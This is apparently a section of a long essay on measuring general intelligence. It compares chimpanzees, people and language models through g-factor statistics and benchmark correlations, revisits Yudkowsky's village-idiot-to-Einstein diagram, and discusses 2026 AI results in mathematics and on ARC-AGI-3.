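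### A chimpanzee takes the test

The results below are guesses from a thought experiment in which a chimpanzee takes the ten-domain test. Nearly all the questions use language, so a chimpanzee would score almost zero on the test as written. The thought experiment therefore assumes that the testers replace words with pictures, objects and food wherever they can.

The animal would still score nothing for reading and writing, mathematics or general knowledge. Chimpanzees can often choose the larger of two quantities, but the mathematics domain covers everything from word problems to calculus. They would earn some points elsewhere, perhaps for remembering where food was the day before, recognising faces and calls, and reacting quickly. The three zeros would make the geometric mean zero and limit the total to 70 per cent, though the real total would surely be much lower.

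GPT-4 has nearly the opposite profile. It earned 18 of its 27 points in the three domains where the chimpanzee gets nothing, and it scored zero for reasoning, memory storage, vision and hearing, where the chimpanzee would probably get most of its points. Even if the two had the same total, they would have few abilities in common.

An adult chimpanzee in the wild nevertheless looks after itself. It finds food in every season, builds a nest each night, avoids leopards and keeps track of its allies and rivals, but none of this earns marks on the test. Hendrycks and colleagues define "self-sustaining AI", which could keep itself running, acquire resources and defend itself, as a separate achievement that might come before or after AGI. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent while relying on people for its electricity, hardware and repairs.

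The measure is human-centred by design, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves out physical skills because they want to measure the mind. But several of their domains depend heavily on culture. Stone Age people had brains like ours, yet they would have scored zero for reading and writing and very little for mathematics. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so their general intelligence would be zero, as would that of any adult today who never learned to read. DeepMind's list suits chimpanzees somewhat better, since it includes motor control, tool use and learning by watching others. However, it ranks everyone against educated adults, so an ape that fell just below the weakest person in the sample would get the same score, 0 per cent, as a beetle that could do nothing.

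The other conclusion is that chimpanzees lack generality. They can look after themselves, but so can beetles, so that ability isn't enough to show generality. A chimpanzee copes well with the problems of a forest, but people have learned to live in deserts and on sea ice, and to do things their ancestors never needed to do. On this view, reading and mathematics are good tests because evolution didn't prepare anyone for them. A Stone Age child could probably have learned both, while even apes raised by people fall far behind children.

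The second conclusion is probably right about chimpanzees, but the score doesn't support it. A chimpanzee and a Stone Age adult would both get zero for reading, and we would need evidence about what each could learn to tell them apart. The test measures abilities already acquired, so it works best for comparing people who have had some chance to acquire them, or machines trained on human writing.

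### Generality without intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, think evaluators should measure generality directly instead of trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, that a good system should do many different tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can reveal intelligence; and realism, that intelligence is a real property that explains success. They argue that evaluators need only the generality assumption.

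They define a model's generality as its expected score on a task drawn at random from the environment where it will work. Suppose half of an assistant's tasks are summaries, 30 per cent are translations and 20 per cent are sums, and it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on them. Its generality is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.79. A different mixture of tasks can give a different figure. The definition also works for a chimpanzee, which would do well on the tasks of a forest and terribly on those of an office. But someone still has to choose the mixture, so the problem of arbitrary weights remains.

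Dhar and colleagues illustrate the three assumptions with engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first engineer trains for all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make conflicting demands. The example shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden general ability, but not that the belief is false, since the first engineer's robot has to cope with the same conflicts.

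They also offer evidence that intelligence tests are poor guides to usefulness. Models that did better on the ARC-AGI puzzles didn't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores. But people may prefer an answer for its tone or style, so the votes are an imperfect measure of ability too.

An average can also hide where a model fails. Two models may have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones, so Dhar and colleagues want to see how success changes with difficulty. They count a model as more general when its successes are less spread out along the scale of difficulty. Under this rule alone, a model that solves only the very easiest tasks counts as more general than one that solves everything up to a high level, because the first model's successes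 are less spread out. The rule therefore needs a separate measure of how much the model can do.

They argue that realism adds nothing useful to an evaluation. They accept that people often do well across many tasks, but think overlap between the tasks could explain this without any general capacity. For example, someone who reads well has an advantage on every test with written questions.

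## Do abilities rise and fall together?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel believe that abilities are only weakly correlated, and their objection to arbitrary weights is strongest if they are right. Psychologists have measured correlations between abilities in people for more than a century, and researchers have more recently measured them in apes and language models.

### Turning many scores into one

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises, and around 0 if they are unrelated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a single quantity known as general intelligence, or g.

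Principal component analysis is a common way to compress such scores. A chart could show each person as a dot, with their vocabulary score on one axis and their arithmetic score on the other. If the two scores correlate, the dots form a cigar-shaped cloud. The cloud's long axis is the first principal component, and a person's position along it summarises both scores fairly well.

The procedure is the same with more tests. The analyst rescales every test so that its mean is 0 and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1. A computer then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights could increase the variance without limit. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

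Researchers usually report what share of the total variance the first component explains. If there are K tests and every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so the total variance of K tests is K. Since the tests are interchangeable, the best weights are equal, at 1/√K each. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (K − 1)r, and dividing by K gives its share of the total. Four tests that all correlate at 0.90 give (1 + 2.7)/4, or 92.5 per cent, which leaves 2.5 per cent for each of the other three components. Four unrelated tests give 25 per cent, so that share is no evidence that four tests are related, but it would be a real finding with a hundred tests. Small samples also produce correlations by chance, so careful analysts check whether random numbers would give a similar result.

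Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. Researchers call the result of either method the "g factor", but percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

### People

People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023). In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that the first component usually explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test scores, and that scores for this general factor, g, correlate at more than 0.95 between independently designed sets of tests. The g scores also help to predict how people do at school and at work. So g doesn't depend on one psychologist's choice of tests, but it doesn't explain about half of the variation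 in people's scores.

Several rival explanations hold that a single cause affects every test. Spearman thought of this cause, g, as a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed the brain's processing speed or the efficiency of a particular brain network.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern doesn't require a single cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Human test scores correlate at roughly the same level, although no process in this imaginary mind is general. Dhar and colleagues' point that reading helps on every written test is a version of the same idea.

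Another explanation is that abilities help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. Abilities that were unrelated in infancy could therefore be correlated by adulthood.

This dispute doesn't matter for ranking people, because the summary score is equally accurate whichever explanation is right. It does matter for the ladder, which treats intelligence as something a mind can have more of. If g has a single cause, strengthening that cause should improve every ability, whereas if Thomson was right, improving one process helps only on the tests that use it.

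### Individual apes

Most ape studies compare averages, so they can't show whether an ape that is good at one task is also good at others. Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, gave the same tasks to 43 apes at Leipzig Zoo every two weeks for a year and a half. With food in one of two cups, the experimenter shook either the full cup, which rattled, or the empty one, so that the ape had to infer that the food was in the other. Apes also chose between five and seven pieces of food, and between one pellet now and two pellets after 20 seconds. In the only social task, the experimenter looked at the ceiling to see whether the ape would look up too.

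More than three quarters of the real variation in the apes' scores came from lasting differences between individuals, and the rest came from things that changed between sessions, such as mood or attention. Scores on several of the food tasks correlated with each other, but scores for following the experimenter's gaze correlated only weakly with most of them. Bohn and colleagues warned that these correlations might reflect motivation or attentiveness instead of a shared ability to reason.

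A second study included more social tasks. In *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026) tested 48 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans on six tasks, ten times over 18 months, and added the same animals' results from other experiments. Individual differences were again mostly stable. The nonsocial tasks, which included reasoning about quantities and remembering which places had already been searched, showed substantial positive correlations. The social tasks did not correlate with the nonsocial ones or with each other, so an ape that was good at following someone's attention was no more likely than the rest to understand communicative cues. Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science that the apes' abilities did not fall into the groups researchers would expect from studying people.

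But unreliable tests could hide a real connection. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences rather than chance, and the highest correlation two tests can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. In the first study, choosing between five and seven pieces of food had a reliability of 0.47, and most of the other tasks had about 0.75. Even if the food task and one of these others measured exactly the same ability, their raw scores would correlate at only about 0.59. The 2023 analysis corrected for this. In the later study, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Great apes show mental differences that do not follow human rules*, reliability ranged from very low to acceptable, and the researchers decided that a task on reasoning about probabilities was unsuitable for comparing individuals.

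Noise probably doesn't explain the result for gaze following, which was one of the more reliable tasks in 2023. But the task may not be a good test of social ability. There was nothing interesting on the ceiling and the apes got no reward for looking, so many gradually stopped. An ape that stopped early might have been a poor judge of human attention, or might have worked out sooner than the others that looking up was pointless.

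The results are therefore evidence against a g factor that covers everything apes do, but they are compatible with a narrower one that covers nonsocial problems. They are weak evidence either way about chimpanzees in particular, because the sample of 48 apes, though large for ape research, is small for this kind of analysis and includes four species. *EVApeCognition* (Sánchez-Amaro, 2026) describes a dataset that may help. It combines results from 150 published studies of 81 apes in Leipzig, and the average ape took part in almost 40 of those studies.

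### A g factor in chimpanzees

In 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about g after giving 99 chimpanzees 13 tasks from a modified version of the battery that Herrmann and colleagues had used. Hopkins told The Conversation that chimpanzees, like humans, "appear to have what would be considered an underlying 'g' factor". In the abstract of their paper, *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, he and his colleagues report that some but not all of the cognitive traits were significantly heritable, and that the same genes might explain variation in more than one of them.

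This factor seems much weaker than the one in people. Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly* reports that the researchers needed four components to explain 54.2 per cent of the variance, and that the first explained only 23.6 per cent. By the formula above, the first component would explain that share if all 13 tests correlated with each other at about 0.17. At 0.47, a typical correlation in people, it would explain 51 per cent.

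Genes accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the first component of the chimpanzees' test scores. That component covers about a quarter of the total variation in scores, so its genetic part comes to roughly 13 per cent of the total. News reports took the 54 per cent figure to mean that about half of the variation in chimpanzee intelligence was genetic.

As Hopkins could point out, chimpanzee tests are short and noisy, which lowers every correlation. So 23.6 per cent is probably an underestimate of how much the abilities have in common, but we don't know how much higher the true figure is. Christoph Völter and colleagues later designed a set of tests to compare executive functions, such as updating memory and resisting an impulse, in chimpanzees and children. They too found low correlations between tasks.

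Scientists have reported something like a g factor in many other animals, including mice, dogs and deer. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, says the factor explains between 30 and 60 per cent of the variation in performance, and notes that the estimate varies with the choice of tasks. If every task requires the animal to learn which colour or place goes with food, a common factor may only show that some animals learn such associations faster.

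### Differences between species

The ladder ranks species, so a g factor among individual chimpanzees is not quite the right evidence for it. Traits can even be correlated one way across species and the opposite way within a species. Larger species of mammal generally live longer than smaller ones, but large dogs die younger than small dogs. Similarly, species that are good at using tools could also be good at learning from others even if, within each species, the best tool users were only average at learning from others.

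Researchers have found signs of such a pattern across primates. In 2006 Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of many laboratory experiments and found that some groups of primates did better than others across different kinds of task. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and similar behaviour in 62 primate species. They corrected for the amount of research on each species, because biologists have watched some far more than others. Species with many reports of one kind of behaviour tended to have many reports of the others, and a single factor summarised most of the differences between species.

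This is the best statistical support for the ladder's lower rungs, and it agrees with Cantlon and Piantadosi's rough ordering of primates, but it is less clear why the abilities correlate. *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, a study of cotton-top tamarins, points out that correlations across species could be spurious, and that only detailed studies within a species can show whether the abilities depend on shared mechanisms. For example, species that live in large groups have more opportunities to deceive and learn from each other, so deception and social learning could correlate without any difference in general ability. Related species also inherit many traits from a common ancestor, so data from ten macaque species can't be counted as ten independent pieces of evidence.

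The experimental results aren't entirely consistent either. Schmitt and colleagues found that monkeys did about as well as apes on Herrmann's battery, and suggested that general intelligence may not have increased from monkeys to apes, and that only particular abilities may have changed. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the animal evidence in 2017 and discussed general intelligence within species separately from general intelligence across species, since neither establishes the other.

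### Language models

AI models are much easier to test than apes because they don't get bored and can answer thousands of questions in a day. Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, as if the models were people taking mental tests. The scores were from March 2024, and the benchmarks covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, and the average was 0.73, far higher than in people. A general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance.

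The factor might be stronger than the human one for two reasons. Half the tests had 300 or more questions, so luck had little effect on the scores. The tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, and none involved spatial reasoning. Neither explanation seems enough. The six shortest tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, while the verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at 0.55 to 0.60.

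Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) tended to have higher general scores, though the gains shrank as the models grew. But Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. They thought it might reflect achievement, meaning how much a model had learned from its training data, rather than an ability to solve new problems.

Part of the correlation comes from models improving over time. Children with bigger feet have larger vocabularies, because both grow with age. Likewise, a model from 2025 will beat one from 2020 at almost everything, so a sample containing both will show high correlations even if the developers improved each ability separately. Epoch AI makes the same point about benchmarks whose results span several years.

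Krakauer tried to measure this effect with 39 major models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so most of the analysis used fewer models and benchmarks. Nineteen models had complete scores on five tests covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. Across these tests, the first component explained 90 per cent of the variance. When Krakauer subtracted each test's average improvement over time, the first component still explained 77 per cent, and all the correlations remained positive. Models that do better on one of these tests therefore tend to do better on the others, even compared with models of the same age.

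Krakauer also argued that the general factor rose and then fell. Leaving out the science test, the results for models released in different periods were:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Share if all correlations were equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92.5% |
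| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 57% |

The last row covers the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer thinks developers had all been taking the same approach, using larger networks and more data, and then began to specialise.

The samples are too small to show this. With four tests and four models, random scores would give a first component that explains about 60 per cent of the variance on average, so 64 per cent is hardly evidence of any structure. Krakauer acknowledges that the last group is too small for a significance test and that the second factor is unconfirmed.

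The earlier fall has better support, because it also appears on the five-test version, where the share dropped from 92 to 77 per cent with seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that progress over time can't explain this, since each period was short. But the period with the higher share lasted 13 months and the next only six, so progress had more time to inflate the correlations in the first. The tests may also have become too easy. Once most models score around 90 per cent, the differences are small and partly due to chance, so the correlations fall even if no model has specialised.

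Removing a common component from test scores automatically produces negative correlations between what remains. For five equally correlated tests, the leftover correlations are always −0.25, whatever the models are like. When Krakauer removed the first component from five tests, seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as further evidence of specialisation, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another, but the average is close to what the method produces by itself. The differences between pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, while school arithmetic and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. That suggests some real grouping, though again in only 19 models.

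### Larger samples

The general factor persists in more recent data. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 configurations that had scores for all 12 chosen benchmarks on a public leaderboard from July 2026. (A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low effort, so some models appear more than once.) The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79 per cent of the variance. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Adjusting for it reduced that factor's share of the variance shared by the tests from 74.5 to about 60 per cent.

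Zhu examined whether benchmarks based on paid work, such as handling a bank's customers or preparing professional documents, measure anything that academic tests miss. The work benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. But when Zhu hid one benchmark of either kind and predicted its scores from the other 11, using three factors gave slightly better predictions than using one, though the advantage depended on the prediction method. This suggests that one number captures most, but not all, of what these tests measure.

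The choice of tests matters too. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten common benchmarks. They then gave at most ten models a version of Raven's matrices, a classic IQ test that involves choosing the picture that completes a pattern. The scores barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on common benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be quite different, but the result suggests that the general factor is partly a product of testing models mostly on text.

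Studies also disagree about the number of factors. Some find one, while Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 and Maimon and colleagues found eight in 2026. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to which models and tests the researchers included. Zhu points out that the rule for deciding which factors to keep also affects the number.

A strong general factor doesn't show what causes it, in AI models or in people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities that would produce about the same scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the scores, so a developer who improves it improves them all. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay for progress on each one because customers want them all.

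Epoch AI found a hint of the second possibility. After general capability, the next component separated models that were good at acting as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics from those with the opposite profile. The models with the strongest agent profile were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025, when the company was concentrating on coding agents. This component was only borderline significant, and a company can change its priorities. Still, if one underlying ability determined everything, concentrating on coding should have improved mathematics just as much.

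### How much the weights matter

AI models' scores on common benchmarks correlate much more strongly than Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected, so the choice of weights matters less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) accepts that one number can't fully describe a model, but finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category.

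A simple calculation shows the difference this makes. Suppose two examiners share out ten tests, so that each ranks the candidates by the average of five tests that the other ignores. This is a far bigger disagreement than most disputes about weights. If all ten tests have equal correlations, the two averages will correlate as follows:

| Population | Assumed correlation between tests | First component of ten tests | Correlation between the two examiners' averages |
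| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees (based on Hopkins's results) | 0.17 | 25% | 0.51 |
| People | 0.47 | 52% | 0.82 |
| AI models (based on Zhu's results) | 0.79 | 81% | 0.95 |

The two examiners would agree closely about AI models and fairly well about people, but they would often disagree about which of two chimpanzees was cleverer. Better tests would increase their agreement about chimpanzees, and more varied tests would probably reduce their agreement about AI.

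Abilities can also be highly correlated across models even if each model has the jagged profile that makes AI seem strange. Every model might be much better at translating than at counting letters, while the best translator is still the best at counting. The correlation depends on how models compare with each other on each task, so a gap between tasks that all models share doesn't lower it.

### Why separate g factors don't make one scale

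Even if better measurements showed a strong g factor in chimpanzees, people and AI models, we still couldn't use these factors to tell which chimpanzee equals which model. The rescaling at the start of the analysis sets each group's average to zero, so a g score only shows how an individual compares with others in its own group. A chimpanzee and a language model could both score 1.5, meaning that each is well above the average for its kind. Adding 50 points to every chimpanzee's result on one test wouldn't change any chimpanzee's g score.

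We could try to solve this by putting everyone into a single analysis, but the general factor might then disappear. In this invented example, three chimpanzees and three models take the same two tests:

| Group | Choosing a route through trees | Fixing a computer program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzees A, B and C | 70, 80, 90 | 10, 20, 30 |
| Models A, B and C | 10, 20, 30 | 70, 80, 90 |

Within each group, scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so one number captures a candidate's results on both. Across all six candidates the correlation is −0.86, because those who do well on one test do badly on the other. When all six are analysed together, the first principal component mostly measures whether a candidate is a chimpanzee or a computer program.

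A shared scale also requires the tests to work the same way in each group. If one puzzle is harder than another for people but easier for models, equal scores on a mixture of the two don't indicate equal ability. Haznitrama and colleagues found such a reversal with Raven's matrices. People get about 81 per cent right when the patterns are pictures, but a small group averaged 43 per cent on a multiple-choice version made of letters and symbols. Models generally did better with the symbols than with the pictures. The study also tested working memory and the ability to switch rules. Across all the conditions, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had a pattern of difficulty similar to people's.

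## Did AI climb the ladder as drawn?

Yudkowsky's 2008 diagram puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. Many readers took it as a forecast that researchers would need decades to build a machine as clever as a chimpanzee and a good while longer to match the village idiot, but that the machine would then pass Einstein almost at once. AI models can now do some things as well as ordinary people and others better than experts, so we can check how long that last step is taking.

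### From brain designs to dates

In the essay, Yudkowsky compares brain designs but doesn't say how long they would take to build. To get a date from the diagram, a reader has to assume that AI developers always take the same time to make a design change of a given size, and that their machines pass through the same designs in the same order. Neither assumption is obvious, because developers might need ten years to find one small change, as Grace's rocket cars suggest, and AI may never have a design between a chimpanzee's and a person's.

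In 2023, one reader rated GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as roughly a chimpanzee, and GPT-4, from 2023, as above the village idiot. The reader calculated that if this step took four years and was 20 times as large as the step from the village idiot to Einstein, Einstein's level should have been about ten weeks away. The reader thought this very unlikely and concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong.

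The answer changes completely with the spacing and the labels. The dates below assume steady progress since February 2019, when GPT-2 came out.

| Assumed spacing | Einstein's level if GPT-4 (March 2023) was the village idiot | Einstein's level if o1 (September 2024) was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chimpanzee to village idiot is 20 times the next step | May 2023 | December 2024 |
| The two steps are equal | April 2027 | April 2030 |
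| Alexander's invented scores of 20, 50 and 200 | August 2043 | August 2052 |

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 someone wrote on X that the idea of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein had proved completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". In his defence, he said that the gap was less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He also said that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He had also won a related bet, apparently with Christiano, about whether an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

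Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, responded that the diagram was the most obvious example of how badly Yudkowsky and his colleagues had misjudged AI, and that as far as he knew they had never publicly faced up to it. This puzzled another reader, who took the essay to be about how much room there is above human intelligence and thought recent models gave no evidence about that. Shlegeris then called his own reading sloppy and said he agreed with the essay's point, though he wished Yudkowsky had been clearer. But Yudkowsky told Shlegeris that he didn't need to retract his criticism. Yudkowsky had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein, but he had not changed his mind about how much room there is above human intelligence.

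How bad the mistake was depends on what Yudkowsky had expected. In a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he had predicted a sudden local rise in AI ability that would take weeks or hours. Alexander once illustrated the idea with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January. By 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, at the time the most famous open problem in mathematics, and started building a ring around the sun. An AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that was more than seven years after GPT-2.

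However, Yudkowsky predicted a sudden rise mainly for AI that improves itself, and people directed nearly all the research in those seven years. The record is therefore evidence against human-led research taking AI through the human range very quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research.

### Why the climb took years

The simplest explanation is Alexander's, that people differ enormously in ability even though their brains are alike. Chess fits this well, since 19 years passed between Chess 4.7 playing like a strong club player in 1978 and Deep Blue beating the world champion in 1997. Go fits less well. Programs stayed at the level of casual players for many years, improved after researchers invented a new way of searching through possible moves, and then jumped from strong amateur play to beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players,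 in 2016. The time a machine needs to cross the human range seems to depend on methods and money as well as on how much people differ.

Another explanation is that language models learn mainly by imitating human writing. The internet has plenty of ordinary writing but very little that shows a genius working out a new theory. Imitation would therefore bring a model quickly to an ordinary human level and then help less, even if the gap between ordinary people and geniuses were small. A critic objected that progress had not slowed, since the length of the tasks that models could complete had grown at least as fast after GPT-4 as before. A defender of the imitation view replied that progress had slowed in another sense, because a single training run takes a network from random numbers to a roughly human level in months, whereas each improvement beyond that has needed new research.

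Models may also use knowledge to make up for weaker reasoning, as a mediocre problem-solver who has memorised every textbook will pass many exams. If extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than better reasoning would, models that mostly gain knowledge will move slowly through the human range. People who favour this explanation point out that a person learns more from a thousand games of Go than a program does. But game-playing networks are far smaller than human brains, and developers have had little reason to make them learn from fewer games, because a program can easily play millions against itself.

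Progress in AI may also seem to slow near the human level because a machine's abilities are uneven. Chess programs could spot short tactical tricks better than any human long before they could beat the best players, because they were worse at strategy. A machine's strengths account for most of what it can do while it is far below people, but its weaknesses matter more near the human level because opponents and employers run into them. Chimpanzees and humans probably have similar weaknesses, so this problem may not have slowed evolution from one to the other. If so, an AI built more like a brain might cross the human range faster.

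Some people think current models aren't on the line at all. In their view, a language model behaves like a person in some respects but runs on a different kind of algorithm, so its progress is little evidence for or against the diagram, and an AI with the right algorithm could still go from village idiot to Einstein very quickly. This could be true. But if no existing model counts as a test, nothing that has happened can refute the diagram, and nobody can use it to predict when anything will happen until someone says how to recognise the right kind of AI.

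### Calling GPT-2 a chimpanzee

The dates in the table also depend on treating GPT-2 as equivalent to a chimpanzee. Size, the obvious physical measure, doesn't support that comparison. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. A chimpanzee's brain has many billions of neurons, each with thousands of connections, so if a parameter is roughly like a connection, GPT-2 was thousands of times too small. By the same measure, models with a trillion parameters would still be too small, although they write working software.

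Performance doesn't support the label either, because GPT-2 and chimpanzees had no tasks in common. GPT-2 could continue a news story but couldn't see, move or remember what it had written the day before. To justify it, someone would need tasks that both could attempt, and a reason to think those tasks mattered more than others.

Without such tasks, people compare AI to very different animals. One participant in the 2023 discussion cited an argument that GPT-4 was at about the level of a raven. Another thought it was far below the village idiot at most of what a person like that uses their brain for, such as navigating a complicated place while controlling a body. The reader who started the discussion replied that this was like calling a dolphin less smart than a squirrel because it can't climb trees.

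The labels do record that GPT-2 was worse than GPT-4. "Chimpanzee" was simply the next rung down from GPT-4's. If we call GPT-2 a mouse and keep the steps equal, AI had climbed two steps by March 2023, and the forecast for Einstein moves from 2027 to 2025.

### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is a better test, because its famous problems are older than AI and a computer can check the proofs. Mukunda (2026) notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for flowing liquids and gases, three years after saying its models were good at grade-school maths. The solution took 88 hours.

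*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a rapid series of AI results in mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a fairly well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A Navier–Stokes result followed in September, and in October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

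The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

Few people expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. According to Williams, superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, gave a 10 per cent chance that at least one more of the Millennium problems, a famous set that includes Riemann and Navier–Stokes, would be solved by the end of the year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters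 and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

In mathematics, AI took about three years to go from schoolwork to problems no one had been able to solve. That is slower than Yudkowsky expected but much faster than Alexander's invented scores suggest. If we accept the doubtful labels for GPT-2 and its successors and count the Riemann proof as Einstein's level, the step from chimpanzee to village idiot took about 2.5 times as long as the step from village idiot to Einstein. If GPT-4 was the village idiot, the ratio is about 1.1, and both ratios are far below 20.

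The results also count against the simplest version of the imitation explanation, since nobody had written these proofs for a model to copy. They fit quite well with a modified version, in which imitation holds models back except where a computer can check their answers and reward the correct ones. It's less clear whether they count against the idea that models rely on knowledge. Tao said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Williams reports that Alpöge's proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

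The proof doesn't show what Claude would have done without a mathematician. Humans working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared work on a 900-page proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the draft.

Yudkowsky considered the Riemann hypothesis the agreed warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and compared the announcement to a private company revealing a million tons of enriched uranium. Williams takes seriously the possibility that AI is now dangerously advanced, but says the ability may also not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as maths and coding, so the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding.

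### The "AGI era"

OpenAI had made a much broader claim in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

Critics asked what the claim meant. One of OpenAI's definitions of AGI is "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI evaluation expert Rebecca Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools. The computer scientist Toby Walsh expected Astra to fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

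Brockman's best evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the software around it. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that with the more helpful software Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. The testers had expected people to remain more efficient. Memorised facts are little help with an unfamiliar puzzle, so these results count against the view that models only make up for weak reasoning with knowledge.

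ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the puzzles have fixed rules and clear endings, which the real world often lacks. A system also doesn't have to be general to score highly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with 72.56 per cent, using a system that can run offline. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that Astra was probably a real advance, but expected it to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

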